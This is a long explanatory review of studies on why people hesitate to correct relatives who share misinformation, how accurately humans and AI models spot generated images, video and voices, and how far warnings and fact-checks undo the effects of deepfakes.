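Fear of conflict can keep people from correcting others even when they aren't expected to defer to an elder. Andrew Chadwick and colleagues at Loughborough University interviewed 102 people in the UK about personal messaging. Chadwick told the journalism site Nieman Lab that he had expected to hear from more people who enthusiastically challenged false messages, but he mostly heard reluctance. One mother saw a false claim about vaccines in a WhatsApp group of about 30 school parents. She messaged a friend separately to check that it was wrong, but said she was "too cowardly" to say so in the group.

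Another interviewee, a retired woman in London, belonged to a family group where her nieces and nephews kept posting conspiracy theories about 5G. She knew the claims were wrong but said nothing. Respect for elders cannot explain her silence, because she was older than they were.

Some of the British interviewees thought it legitimate to challenge falsehoods in public debate but inappropriate among friends. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people talk about fake news, offers a reason. Friends and relatives talk in private mainly to strengthen their bond, so whether a story is accurate often matters less. To them, a correction may seem to miss the point of the conversation.

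People interviewed in India and Nigeria for the Shorenstein Center report had similar feelings. Those who would correct only close friends felt it was not "their place" to correct anyone else. Some thought people should decide for themselves what is true, and others thought correction was pointless because those who share false stories do not care about accuracy. One said the senders had an agenda and correcting them would only make the corrector look naive, which is again a worry about losing face.

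The team recruited half of its 60 interviewees from a list of journalists and fact-checkers, yet it found only four people who routinely corrected others on WhatsApp: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor. Nearly all the interviewees said they were willing to check doubtful messages before forwarding them, but only a few could give a recent example. People therefore probably overstate their good habits somewhat in interviews.

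Closeness seems to have had different effects in the Delhi and British interviews. In Delhi it allowed people to be blunt, whereas Chadwick describes people who were very anxious about provoking conflict with family and close friends. The size of the audience may explain part of the difference, since the mother in the school group was facing 30 people, many of whom she probably hardly knew. The difference may also depend on how confident people are that the relationship would survive an argument. A granddaughter may be more confident of this with her grandmother than friends are with each other.

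Waddell's survey of 595 Americans fits the second explanation. People whose families had a history of conflict were less inclined to correct a relative, while those whose families talked openly about many subjects were more inclined to do so. People from families that expected everyone to hold the same views were also more inclined, though one might expect such families to discourage contradiction. Perhaps families that value agreement see one member's false belief as a concern for everyone. However, Waddell asked about intentions, and many people who think they would speak up do not.

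### What people do instead of saying "that's fake"

Many people who want to correct a friend or relative look for a way to dispute the claim without making it personal, and one of the most common is to move the conversation out of the chat. In *From avoider to challenger*, Scott, Cecchinato and Warner (2026) combined three British studies and sorted the participants into five types. The largest type was people who were close to the person sharing misinformation and willing to challenge them face to face. Earlier research suggests that people prefer talking in person because they can see the other person's reaction and put things right if it goes badly. The disadvantage in the niece's case is that her cousins would never hear what she told her uncle over lunch.

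A much smaller group was comfortable correcting people online. They lived apart from the person they were correcting and already talked to them mostly online. They relied on links to outside sources and brought in other relatives to help.

The sizes of these types are a weak guide to the British population. The three studies were 10 interviews, a survey of 100 people about an imagined situation, and a survey of 61 of those 100 about their own experiences, so the five types are based on at most 110 people. Of the 100, 68 were under 40 and only seven were 60 or over. The researchers did not record what the misinformation was about, although the Indian interviews suggest that this matters a great deal.

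Links can help people correct relatives without contradicting them directly, a use that the survey experiments could not show. A lawyer in Delhi sent her extended family "more informative" links because she did not want to write the words "you're wrong". The contradiction then came from the institution behind the link instead of from her. Stöckel and colleagues found that adding a link made a comment almost no more persuasive, but a link may make a nervous relative willing to comment at all.

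An explanation can also spare the other person embarrassment. Another of Malhotra and Pearce's interviewees, whose mother had shared a false claim about a hand sanitiser and COVID-19, told her the claim was probably a marketing strategy and showed her a World Health Organization report. He played down the idea of a scam so that she would not feel stupid. Telling an uncle that thousands of people fell for the flood video can spare him embarrassment in a similar way.

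Other interviewees in Delhi avoided mentioning the message. One told her parents, in a sweet tone, that forwarded messages in general were not authentic. Another warned his family that anyone could edit videos, images and articles. Such general warnings are polite because they accuse nobody, but the uncle has to work out that they apply to his flood video. They also give him a reason to doubt genuine footage. Unlike a correction of one item, a general warning could therefore lower belief in everything without making people better at telling true from false.

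Some people raised the wider subject instead. After relatives shared a conspiracy theory about a celebrity's death, one young woman talked to them about the contempt for women that she thought lay behind it. Malhotra and Pearce had not seen this tactic in earlier research on correction. It suits falsehoods that grow out of a prejudice, because correcting one story would leave the prejudice intact. It would be less useful against the flood video, which may have no deeper belief behind it.

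Questions and jokes leave the sharer room to back down. One student in Feng and colleagues' study asked her mother whether she really believed what she had sent, and others asked relatives where they had found a story. In the British studies, people who were unsure whether they had a right to interfere sometimes used humour to avoid seeming to force an opinion on anyone. But the sharer can enjoy a joke and still believe the false claim.

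Michigan Public (2024) describes workshops on false rumours and deepfakes for the Vietnamese community around Seattle. The organisers say "rumors" or "misleading content" instead of "misinformation", which they think has become politicised. They advise people to find out why a relative believes a story before intervening. That takes patience, and the relative may be forwarding the story in the meantime.

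People also turn to allies. One woman in the Loughborough interviews saw a friend post a false claim about Brexit in a small group. She and several others discussed privately how to respond, then replied to him together, citing a number of news sources. Consulting others can also improve accuracy, since some interviewees were unsure they had the facts right.

However, asking for help can spread the claim. *Accidental Spreaders* (Scott, Warner and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 people in the UK, found that those who sought support from friends and family before correcting someone sometimes passed on the misinformation by accident. The risk should be smaller if the niece consults a cousin who is already in the group and has seen the video. If she sends it to a friend to ask whether it looks fake, she creates another copy, which the friend may forward without her question.

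### When people do speak

The interviewees who had tried correcting relatives complained more often that it was useless than that it had caused a rift. Of the 15 students in Feng and colleagues' study who described meeting misinformation, nine had confronted a sender, eight had let something pass, and two had done both. Most of those who had confronted a relative saw no point in doing so repeatedly, because the relative kept forwarding messages without checking them. One had corrected people for a while a couple of years earlier, then given up.

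*Children, Parents, and Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) reports the same weariness in a parent who used to be blunt with extended family about political conspiracy theories, believing that relatives did not need careful handling. The parent had since stopped, joking that it would be easier to train grasshoppers.

Some corrections worked. The young man whose mother had shared the sanitiser claim said that the explanation and the report together had convinced her, though this is only his account. Some attempts to be kind went wrong. A student in the United States, whose mother had sent her alarming figures about COVID-19 there, tried to comfort her by saying that this was misinformation and that America was doing fine. The student admitted to the interviewers that it wasn't, and that her mother's sources had exaggerated a real problem.

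Confrontations that damaged a relationship usually seem to have limited it rather than ended it. A man in the Loughborough interviews told a friend that he was out of his mind to believe that COVID vaccines contained microchips. The friend said he had to go and broke off the conversation. The two still chat often on WhatsApp, but never about vaccines, so the man has no further chance to correct his friend on that subject.

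These accounts probably understate the worst outcomes. Interviewees volunteered, and somebody whose family has stopped speaking to her over a forwarded message may not want to discuss it with a stranger. People may also challenge only the relatives who they think will take it well, in which case the accounts leave out the corrections that would have been most likely to go badly.

There is less evidence on whether a conversation can repair the damage. The British face-to-face challengers chose to talk in person with this possibility in mind, but their preference doesn't show that it works. *Journeys of Parents with LGBTQ+ Children* (2026), an interview study, suggests that the relationship sometimes has to be repaired before false beliefs change. The parents held false beliefs that were fed by worry for their children. Facts alone had not been enough, and the parents let go of these beliefs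 after they healed the relationship and came to see themselves as supportive. The study describes parents who reached that point, so it offers little evidence about families that never did. Few false items touch a family as deeply as these did, and mentioning something like a flood video should not require a reconciliation first.

### Do the fears match what happens?

People may expect correction to cause more harm than it does. Gurgun, Arden-Close and colleagues surveyed 250 social media users in the UK and found that they misjudged the consequences of challenging others and how acceptable it is. Gurgun, Noman and colleagues compared British and Arab respondents and found that both groups overestimated the damage to relationships and the chance that a challenge would fail. British respondents worried more about causing offence or embarrassment, while Arab respondents were more likely to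 underestimate how acceptable other people found challenging others. Those who misjudged the harm to others or the social rules were less likely to speak up.

Researchers usually identify a misperception of this kind by comparing what people expect of others with what those others say about themselves, so the benchmark is also a self-report. Most people would like to think they could take a correction gracefully, but some of them would be furious if a relative corrected them in front of the family. The actual harm to the relationship may be less than correctors fear but greater than the people being corrected say it would be.

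*Peer correction of misinformation on social media* is the survey that comes closest to measuring harm to relationships directly. The researchers asked people about civil and uncivil corrections they had made and what happened to the relationships afterwards. Of the 1,513 people who began the survey, 686 (45%) took part in all three rounds. Repeated rounds help establish whether a quarrel came before or after a correction. But the answers come only from the correctors, who may not notice that a cousin has muted them, or may blame a correction for a coolness that has another cause.

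Civility may matter more for preserving the relationship than for correcting the belief. In Bode, Vraga and Tully's experiment, insulting replies worked about as well as polite ones on onlookers, but relatives will usually see each other again after an insult.

There is even less experimental evidence on how people come to feel about someone who corrects them. In Wang and Kashian's experiment, the form of a correction affected trust in the close friend who endorsed it. The result does not show whether correcting someone reduces trust, because both versions contained a correction and the participants had not shared the false claim themselves. Researchers could test this directly by asking pairs of real relatives to rate each other, arranging for some to receive a correction and others an ordinary message, and repeating the ratings some weeks later.

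How much a correction harms a relationship probably depends on how close the two people are and on their culture. In *Evaluating the Effects of Culture and Relationship Strength on Misinformation Challenging Behaviours*, Scott, Cecchinato and colleagues (2023) gave 100 people in the UK, half of them from multicultural backgrounds, scenarios involving close and weak ties. The strength of the tie and the participants' backgrounds affected the obstacles they foresaw and what they said they would do. Even a well-measured average for that harm would therefore hide large differences between families.

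### What silence costs

Chadwick and colleagues argue that when nobody objects to a false post, the group seems to accept it, which can make the post more credible and help it spread. Some people go further and pretend to agree. One of Feng and colleagues' students had relatives who believed that rinsing the nose with saline prevented COVID-19. When they asked whether the student was doing it, the student falsely said yes to avoid a long argument, which gave them the impression that the student shared their belief.

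Keeping quiet can also harm the relationship it is meant to protect. The retired woman in London had stopped reading much of what her nieces and nephews sent. Five of the 16 students in the United States ignored messages from particular senders, and one found it easier to delete whole group chats. All of these people had encountered misinformation, and some had never challenged it. An uncle whose niece mutes him loses some contact with her without knowing why. She also won't see the next fake he sends, so the group loses someone who might have spotted it.

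The uncle might also prefer to know about his mistake. In Bode and Vraga's 2020 survey, about two thirds of Americans approved of people responding to misinformation, and the young Singaporeans whom Ng and Neyazi interviewed were more willing to correct their own mistakes than other people's. Someone willing to post his own correction might be grateful for a private message that let him do so. He would save face, and the cousins would hear the truth from the person who had misled them. But approving of correction in general is easier than welcoming it from one's niece, and these studies can't show how many uncles would welcome it.

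The risk of a quarrel adds up when one person does all the correcting. Suppose one correction in 20 caused a lasting quarrel. A niece who corrected 20 items in a year would have a 64% chance of at least one such quarrel (1 − 0.95²⁰), but a 19% chance if she corrected only the four most harmful items. The rate is invented, and in practice she would know which relatives are likely to take offence, but the example shows why it can be reasonable to let some things go. Several of the students in the United States did this when they judged a claim harmless, such as the advice to gargle salt water. Even the British participants who thought correcting distant acquaintances was too much effort would talk about a false claim when they saw a risk to other people.

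## Tests of whether people can recognise generated media

Even people who are willing to correct a relative for sharing a fake video must first notice that it is fake. Researchers test this ability by showing people genuine and generated items and asking which are which. Usually about half are generated, so a person who guesses gets 50% right on average.

That average combines two kinds of error. Someone who misses a fake leaves it uncorrected, while someone who takes a genuine clip for a fake may wrongly correct the person who shared it. The share of fakes that people catch means little on its own, because it also depends on how often they call things fake. A viewer who can't tell real from fake but calls a third of all clips fake will catch a third of the fakes, and one who calls everything fake will catch them all.

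### Still images

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,203 undergraduates at the University of Florida to rate 200 faces, half of them generated, from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). The students called 31% of the generated faces fake, but also 33% of the genuine ones, so a face being called fake was no evidence that it was generated. On average, they classified 49% of the faces correctly. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, which is several years old.

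Newer generators fooled people less in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a web experiment in which 1,664 adults aged 20 to 69 each judged whether 20 portraits were real or AI-generated. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made the AI portraits in July 2025 by recreating real photographs. Participants were right 85% of the time, with almost no bias towards either answer.

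Viewers have done much worse in other tests with recent images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on pictures chosen to be difficult, with fakes made in Midjourney. They scored 54%, and repeated attempts helped little. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes an experiment in which 126 adults rated generated faces as more real than photographs, which is worse than guessing.

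This spread probably comes mostly from the choice of pictures. Participants in Kim and Kim's experiment who looked for odd texture or a painting-like appearance did better than others, so those portraits had a style that viewers could learn to recognise. The pictures that circulate widely may be more like Pavão's, because people who spot a fake at once are less likely to forward it.

### Video

People did better on video than on stills in the Florida research. In a second experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking and recognised 75% of the genuine ones and 50% of the fakes, an average of 63%. The fakes came from a collection published in 2020 and were made by swapping or altering faces in real footage. Current generators create the whole scene, so this advantage may no longer hold.

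In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make videos of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made with older methods of altering faces, but only 52.6% of the new ones. They correctly judged 76% of the genuine clips that went with the new fakes.

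Viewers identified 52.6% of the new AI-generated clips as fake, which is a better result than the "barely above chance" that Shykula and colleagues describe. The same viewers called only 24% of the genuine clips fake, and they should have called perfectly convincing fakes "fake" at about the same rate. On average, then, they were still seeing something wrong with the new clips. Results varied widely by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine and 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 had built from a real opening frame, which they essentially could not tell from real footage.

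Results were similar for videos of everyday subjects. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the genuine ones.

The test closest to the Nepal flood video is in Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* The researchers gave video generators the opening frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had them generate what followed. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as generated, 52.9% of those from commercial generators, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook the same 633 generated clips for real footage, so if one family member believes a clip,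 the others may well believe it too.

Studies also disagree about which generated videos are harder to recognise, so they offer no simple rule about which clips to distrust. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers were better at recognising videos generated from a still image (79%) than those generated from a text description (43%). In Shykula and colleagues' test, videos that started from a real image were harder to recognise.

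### Voices

People often fail to recognise generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and others in which participants judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and were right about whether a voice was generated about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and on average scored below chance, often mistaking human recordings for artificial ones. They listened for hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which current speech software can reproduce.

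Families might be better at recognising generated voice notes that imitate a relative than ones supposedly from a politician or an eyewitness.

### How the results have moved

People were already poor at recognising media from earlier generators. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 participants scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. They recognised 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the generated ones, so most of their errors were mistaking generated items for authentic ones. Adding the soundtrack to the same videos raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%, which suggests that results on the silent clips in the newer tests slightly understate what people can do at home.

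Other older tests were easier. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a quiz in which 50,444 people recognised 76% of the generated photographs and 74% of the authentic ones. Scores from different quizzes are hard to compare because each quiz's designers decide how difficult it is.

Comparing generations of software within one test is safer. The research group Epoch AI did this in Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, where American adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models and 54% of images from models released since 2025. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers similarly scored 17 to 22 points lower on new kinds of fake video than on older ones. The newest generators in both comparisons are at least nine months old.

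### Accuracy by age, and the household's checker

Older people judge written headlines better than younger people do, but they are worse at judging generated pictures. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on portraits fell with age, from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 87.7% in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties.

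Accuracy declined faster with age on phones, by about 0.6 percentage points per year, than on computers, where it fell by about 0.2. Over forty years, the gap is 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. A larger screen may help an older relative, but participants chose their own device, and few of the older ones used a computer. People who said they had seen more generated images or felt more able to spot them did better, which accounted for part of the age difference.

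Older people also did worse in other tests. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, older adults recognised fewer videos but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. In the Florida experiment with 126 adults, older participants had a stronger tendency to find generated faces more real than photographs. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, accuracy fell most steeply with age for audio and for video with sound. An uncle is thus more likely than his niece to believe a fake voice note, and may not realise it. An aunt whom the family relies on to judge written rumours could be one of its least reliable judges of video.

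Families cannot rely on their youngest members to recognise generated media. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children correctly judged whether a human or an AI had made something 49% of the time, compared with 59% for adults given the same material. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (June 2026) compares older adults with children and notes that little research has examined whether older people can recognise generated images.

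Young adults are the obvious people to check media for a household, and they are clearly better than their parents at recognising generated portraits. But the students in Shykula and colleagues' test, most of them from technical universities, missed nearly half of the new fake videos. The Florida undergraduates, whose average age was about 20, did no better than chance on faces. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that training people to look at the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy. How long such training stays useful depends on how soon generators stop making the mistakes it teaches people to spot.

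### What a relative's suspicion is worth

In the earlier example, a niece who caught eight fakes in ten and wrongly suspected one genuine item in ten still left her family slightly worse informed. The detection tests suggest that her eye for video is weaker than that. Suppose again that 10 items in 100 are fake, but that she flags 60% of the fakes and 40% of the genuine ones:

- fakes flagged: 0.60 × 10 = 6
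- genuine videos flagged: 0.40 × 90 = 36
- share of flags that are right: 6 ÷ (6 + 36) = 14%

If a video has a 10% chance of being fake, and a viewer is one and a half times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine video, her suspicion raises that chance to only 14%.

All three inputs are assumptions, but the 60% and 40% are close to what Xue and colleagues measured. The 10% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forgery, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If half of the family's videos were fake, 60% of the niece's flags would be right. The share of fakes in a family chat is probably well below Farid's estimate, because the chat also contains birthday and holiday clips.

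The table shows the same calculation with measured rates, still assuming that 10% of items are fake. The last two rows are for AI models that Kim and colleagues tested on the portraits.

| Who judged what | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The niece in the example | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Students, older fake faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 31% | 33% | 9% |
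| Students, older fake videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| American adults, everyday videos (Xue and colleagues) | 61.5% | 36.5% | 16% |
| Students, new videos of speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24% | 20% |
| Adults of all ages, portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 84.7% | 14.3% | 40% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, portraits | 100% | 22.7% | 33% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 87.1% | 1.5% | 87% |

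Claude Fable 5 caught every fake, but two thirds of its flags would be wrong in a family where fakes are uncommon. Avoiding false alarms matters most in such a family, so GPT-5.6 Sol would be far more useful. It missed one fake in eight but almost never flagged a genuine photograph.

This evidence suggests that a family member could use a chatbot to check a suspicious portrait, but chatbots are less reliable with video. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, January 2026) reported that three leading chatbots failed to recognise unwatermarked Sora videos in 78% to 95% of prompts. Fake videos are even harder to detect after passing through several accounts. When Liang and colleagues simulated how clips circulate on social media, the share of fakes that specially trained AI models caught fell from 46% to 1.4%.

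The experiments make people judge every item, whereas a relative can stay silent when she is unsure. If the niece speaks only when something is plainly wrong, she might flag 30% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine videos (these rates are also invented). That would produce 3 correct flags and 4.5 wrong ones, so 40% of her flags would be right instead of 14%. She would miss seven fakes out of ten but make about 31 fewer false accusations.

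Selective flagging works only if a relative is more often right when she feels sure. The evidence is mixed. Kim and Kim found that people who were confident in their ability tended to be more accurate. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, though, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% right and were on average 62% sure of their answers, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% sure. A relative's confident tone is therefore a poor guide to how accurate she is. Speed may be a better sign. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 6.5 seconds over correct answers and 8.7 over wrong ones, though this could mean that some clips were easier than others.

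Overconfidence may also affect what people share. Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to share each video in a chat with family or friends. Participants whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share videos they believed were genuine and less willing to share those they believed were generated. The experiment cannot establish that certainty caused these differences.

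The niece can also get more of her flags right by paying attention to the source. If half the videos from a particular page have turned out to be fake, 60% of her flags on that page will be right, even though she is still poor at spotting fakes.

### Checking where it came from

In *Through the eyes of seniors*, Huang, Chun and colleagues (2026) had 30 people aged 55 and over keep a diary for three weeks about how they identified deepfakes. Their strategies relied on the source, other people's endorsement, the media itself or the content. Both common combinations of these included source and endorsement, but only one included the media itself. Participants used more combinations as the weeks went on.

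Using more strategies doesn't necessarily make people right more often, and keeping a diary may itself have made these 30 people more careful. Still, the study shows what detection tests leave out. *As Good as a Coin Toss* deliberately gave participants no captions, no comments from other users and no way to look up the source. In a family chat, relatives can take silence or a cousin's heart emoji as an endorsement, and the niece's reply changes the evidence they have for judging the post.

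Endorsement is only as good as the people who give it. Provenance, the record of where an item came from and who made it, gives firmer ground. For the flood video, the niece could work through a few questions:

1. Where did her uncle get it, and who posted the earliest copy she can find?
2. Does that account have a history of filming in the place, or of posting generated clips?
3. Does a search on a still frame turn up an older event or a copy with an AI label?
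4. Do other cameras show the same street, or does a news organisation with someone there confirm it?

None of these checks requires her to find a flaw in the picture. A better generator removes the flaws, but it cannot by itself provide independent footage of the same water from another window. That is why Mengdi Zhu, one of the Florida researchers, told the university in *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* that people do not need to detect everything themselves but should look for evidence to support what they see.

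Suppose the search finds clear proof of fakery, such as the maker's own post, for half of the fakes, and misleads her about one genuine video in a hundred. If 10 of 100 videos were fake, she would correctly flag 5 and wrongly flag about 1, so roughly 85% of her flags would be right. These rates are again invented, and she could not run such a search on 100 videos, only on the few she was about to dispute.

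A missing record of where a picture or video came from proves little, because a genuine video that a neighbour filmed and sent to one group has no public history either. Ocean State Media's *AI-Generated Images Can Exploit How Your Mind Works* soundly recommends checking who posted a picture and running a reverse image search. It adds that missing metadata, the technical details stored inside a file, may mean that a picture is generated, but almost every image forwarded on WhatsApp would fail that test. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a clip is fake, but a missing one is no evidence that the clip is real, since people can easily remove the watermark that Sora adds.

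Sometimes nobody can tell whether an item was generated. A niece correcting a relative can then accurately say "I can't find where this came from" without making a claim she might have to take back.

### The liar's dividend

False alarms may also add to the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake. In the example above, the niece raised 36 false alarms for every 6 correct flags.

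People are willing to disbelieve genuine recordings. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed participants five videos and warned them that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, and the rest marked at least one genuine video as fake. Choosing one video at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. Among people given no warning, 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who saw a deepfake.

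Participants in the newer tests also often mistook genuine clips for fakes, rejecting 24% of them in Shykula and colleagues' test and 36.5% in Xue and colleagues'. These figures probably overstate how suspicious people are in everyday life, because participants knew that some items would be fake. Shykula and colleagues did not tell their volunteers how many of the 30 clips were fake, but the volunteers' answers still clustered around an even split between real and fake.

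This evidence shows that people will doubt genuine footage, but not that a politician gains by encouraging that doubt, which is the other half of the liar's dividend. To measure that gain, researchers would need to show everyone the same genuine, damaging clip, show only some of them the politician calling it fake, and compare how the two groups judge the politician.

A denial from the person shown in a clip is weak evidence that the clip is fake. It helps only if people deny fakes more often than real footage, and anyone caught on camera has good reason to deny both. If an uncle dismisses an awkward clip of a politician he admires, his niece can ask him where it came from, as she should ask herself before disputing a clip he shares. A full recording of the event or a second camera angle can prove either of them wrong.

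## What happens when generated media is corrected

Even if the niece has found the maker's own post and can tell her family for certain that the flood video is generated, her message may not undo the video's effects. People who accept that a clip is fake can still use it as evidence or keep the dislike it stirred up. Researchers have tested this with warnings, platform labels, notes from readers and journalists' fact-checks. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a friend or relative corrects a generated picture, recording or video, so the effect within families has to be inferred from these studies.

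### Judging by a video known to be fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with videos they had made themselves, so no participant could have seen them before. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which John Carter, an invented local official, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had swapped one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". A comparison group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

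In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake with the warning and 100 saw the comparison version. The warned group rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average and the comparison group at −0.40. The warned group also thought him less suitable for public office.

The second experiment, with 275 people, included groups who received no warning or only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It also tested a genuine version of the video. The table shows the percentage of people who judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

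| Warning before the video | Deepfake: guilt rating | Deepfake: guilty because of the video | Genuine video: guilt rating | Genuine video: guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 86.5% | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| General reminder | 0.73 | 62.5% | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.29 | 65.8% |

The comparison group's rating was −0.29, so the deepfake without a warning raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about 63%. The third experiment used a fully generated video in which an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Among its 223 British participants, the share who thought her guilty because of the deepfake was 87.5% without a warning and 56% with one.

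Only some of the remaining effect comes from people who did not believe the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 (54%) still relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the other two experiments, the shares were 45% and 50%.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation. Because Carter and the deepfake were both fictional, participants may have judged him as they would a film character, whose crimes count within the story even though an actor performed them. The first experiment gives this some support. The 52 people who accepted that the video was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole group of 75, so the 23 who did not accept it must have given about the same rating, although they had much more reason to think Carter guilty. The third experiment better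 fits the idea that viewers treated the video as evidence. Its averages imply a rating of about 1.6 among warned viewers who did not accept that the video was fake, compared with 0.67 among those who did.

The people who "believed the warning" seem to include some who said only that the video was "maybe" a deepfake. Someone that unsure can reasonably say that Carter is maybe guilty. The experiments therefore show that a video keeps much of its influence after a warning, but they are weaker evidence that people rely on a video they are certain is fake.

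*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a generated podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no clip. A deepfake warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the control group's. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard in a voiceover that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even combined with the warning, this reduced the clip's effect by only about half.

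Psychologists explain this kind of continued influence by proposing that people build a mental account of an event, and that a correction can leave a gap in it. Someone who learns that the accusation was fake still has to explain an injured woman and a car that drove off, and the politician is the only suspect anyone has offered. If that is why the accusation lingers, a correction should work better when it includes what really happened, but the experiments did not test this. The warning in the experiments also described the content only as "likely to be false", so a little remaining suspicion was not unreasonable.

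A relative's correction, such as "I think that's AI," is often both uncertain and leaves out what happened instead. A niece correcting a deepfake of a politician insulting farmers could add what he said at the event, if she can find it.

### The event and the person

A correction can change whether viewers believe an event happened without changing how they feel about the person in the clip, or the reverse. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues measured both in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They ran their experiments in 2021 with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes the design in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Participants saw either a genuine political address or a manipulated one.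 In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants. Some participants then read a fact-check that rebutted the statements point by point.

Participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches. The fact-check lowered belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations, which had suffered most among their own supporters. Americans who saw the fake twice thought even less of the politician but did not find the words more believable. This would be a reason not to repost the clip when debunking it in a family group.

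The damage had largely faded by the last survey, five days after the first. This may be partly because Pelosi and Buma were well known, so people had years of other impressions of them, whereas all anyone knew about John Carter came from the video. A deepfake of a local teacher might do more lasting harm than one of a national politician, though these experiments did not compare the two. Outside an experiment, people may also see the same clip again before the first impression has faded.

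The experiment in *Beyond Credibility* compared a deepfake with a crudely edited video and a genuine video in a false context, all carrying the same false message from the same politician. Participants rated the deepfake low in credibility, but it still harmed their view of the politician.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a more hopeful result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice worsened people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, whether they were made with AI or simpler editing. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

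The two results may differ because the damage had different causes. If people think less of a politician because they believe he took a bribe, showing that he didn't removes the reason. Hameleers and colleagues' participants already doubted the Pelosi video, so the fact-check had little belief left to remove. Their dislike must have come from something else, perhaps from seeing her next to those words. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and the fact-checks may also have differed in quality.

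Corrections of generated images can work very well when belief in an event is the only outcome measured. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) paired 20 generated pictures with false headlines about animals, accidents, disasters and strange phenomena, and 20 genuine pictures with true headlines. The 212 American participants rated how realistic each picture was and how far they believed the headline, from 0 to 10. The more realistic they found a picture, and the more it seemed to prove the headline, the more they believed a false story. After they learned which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the pictures' realism no longer affected belief. Realism also didn't affect how well they remembered the corrections a week later.

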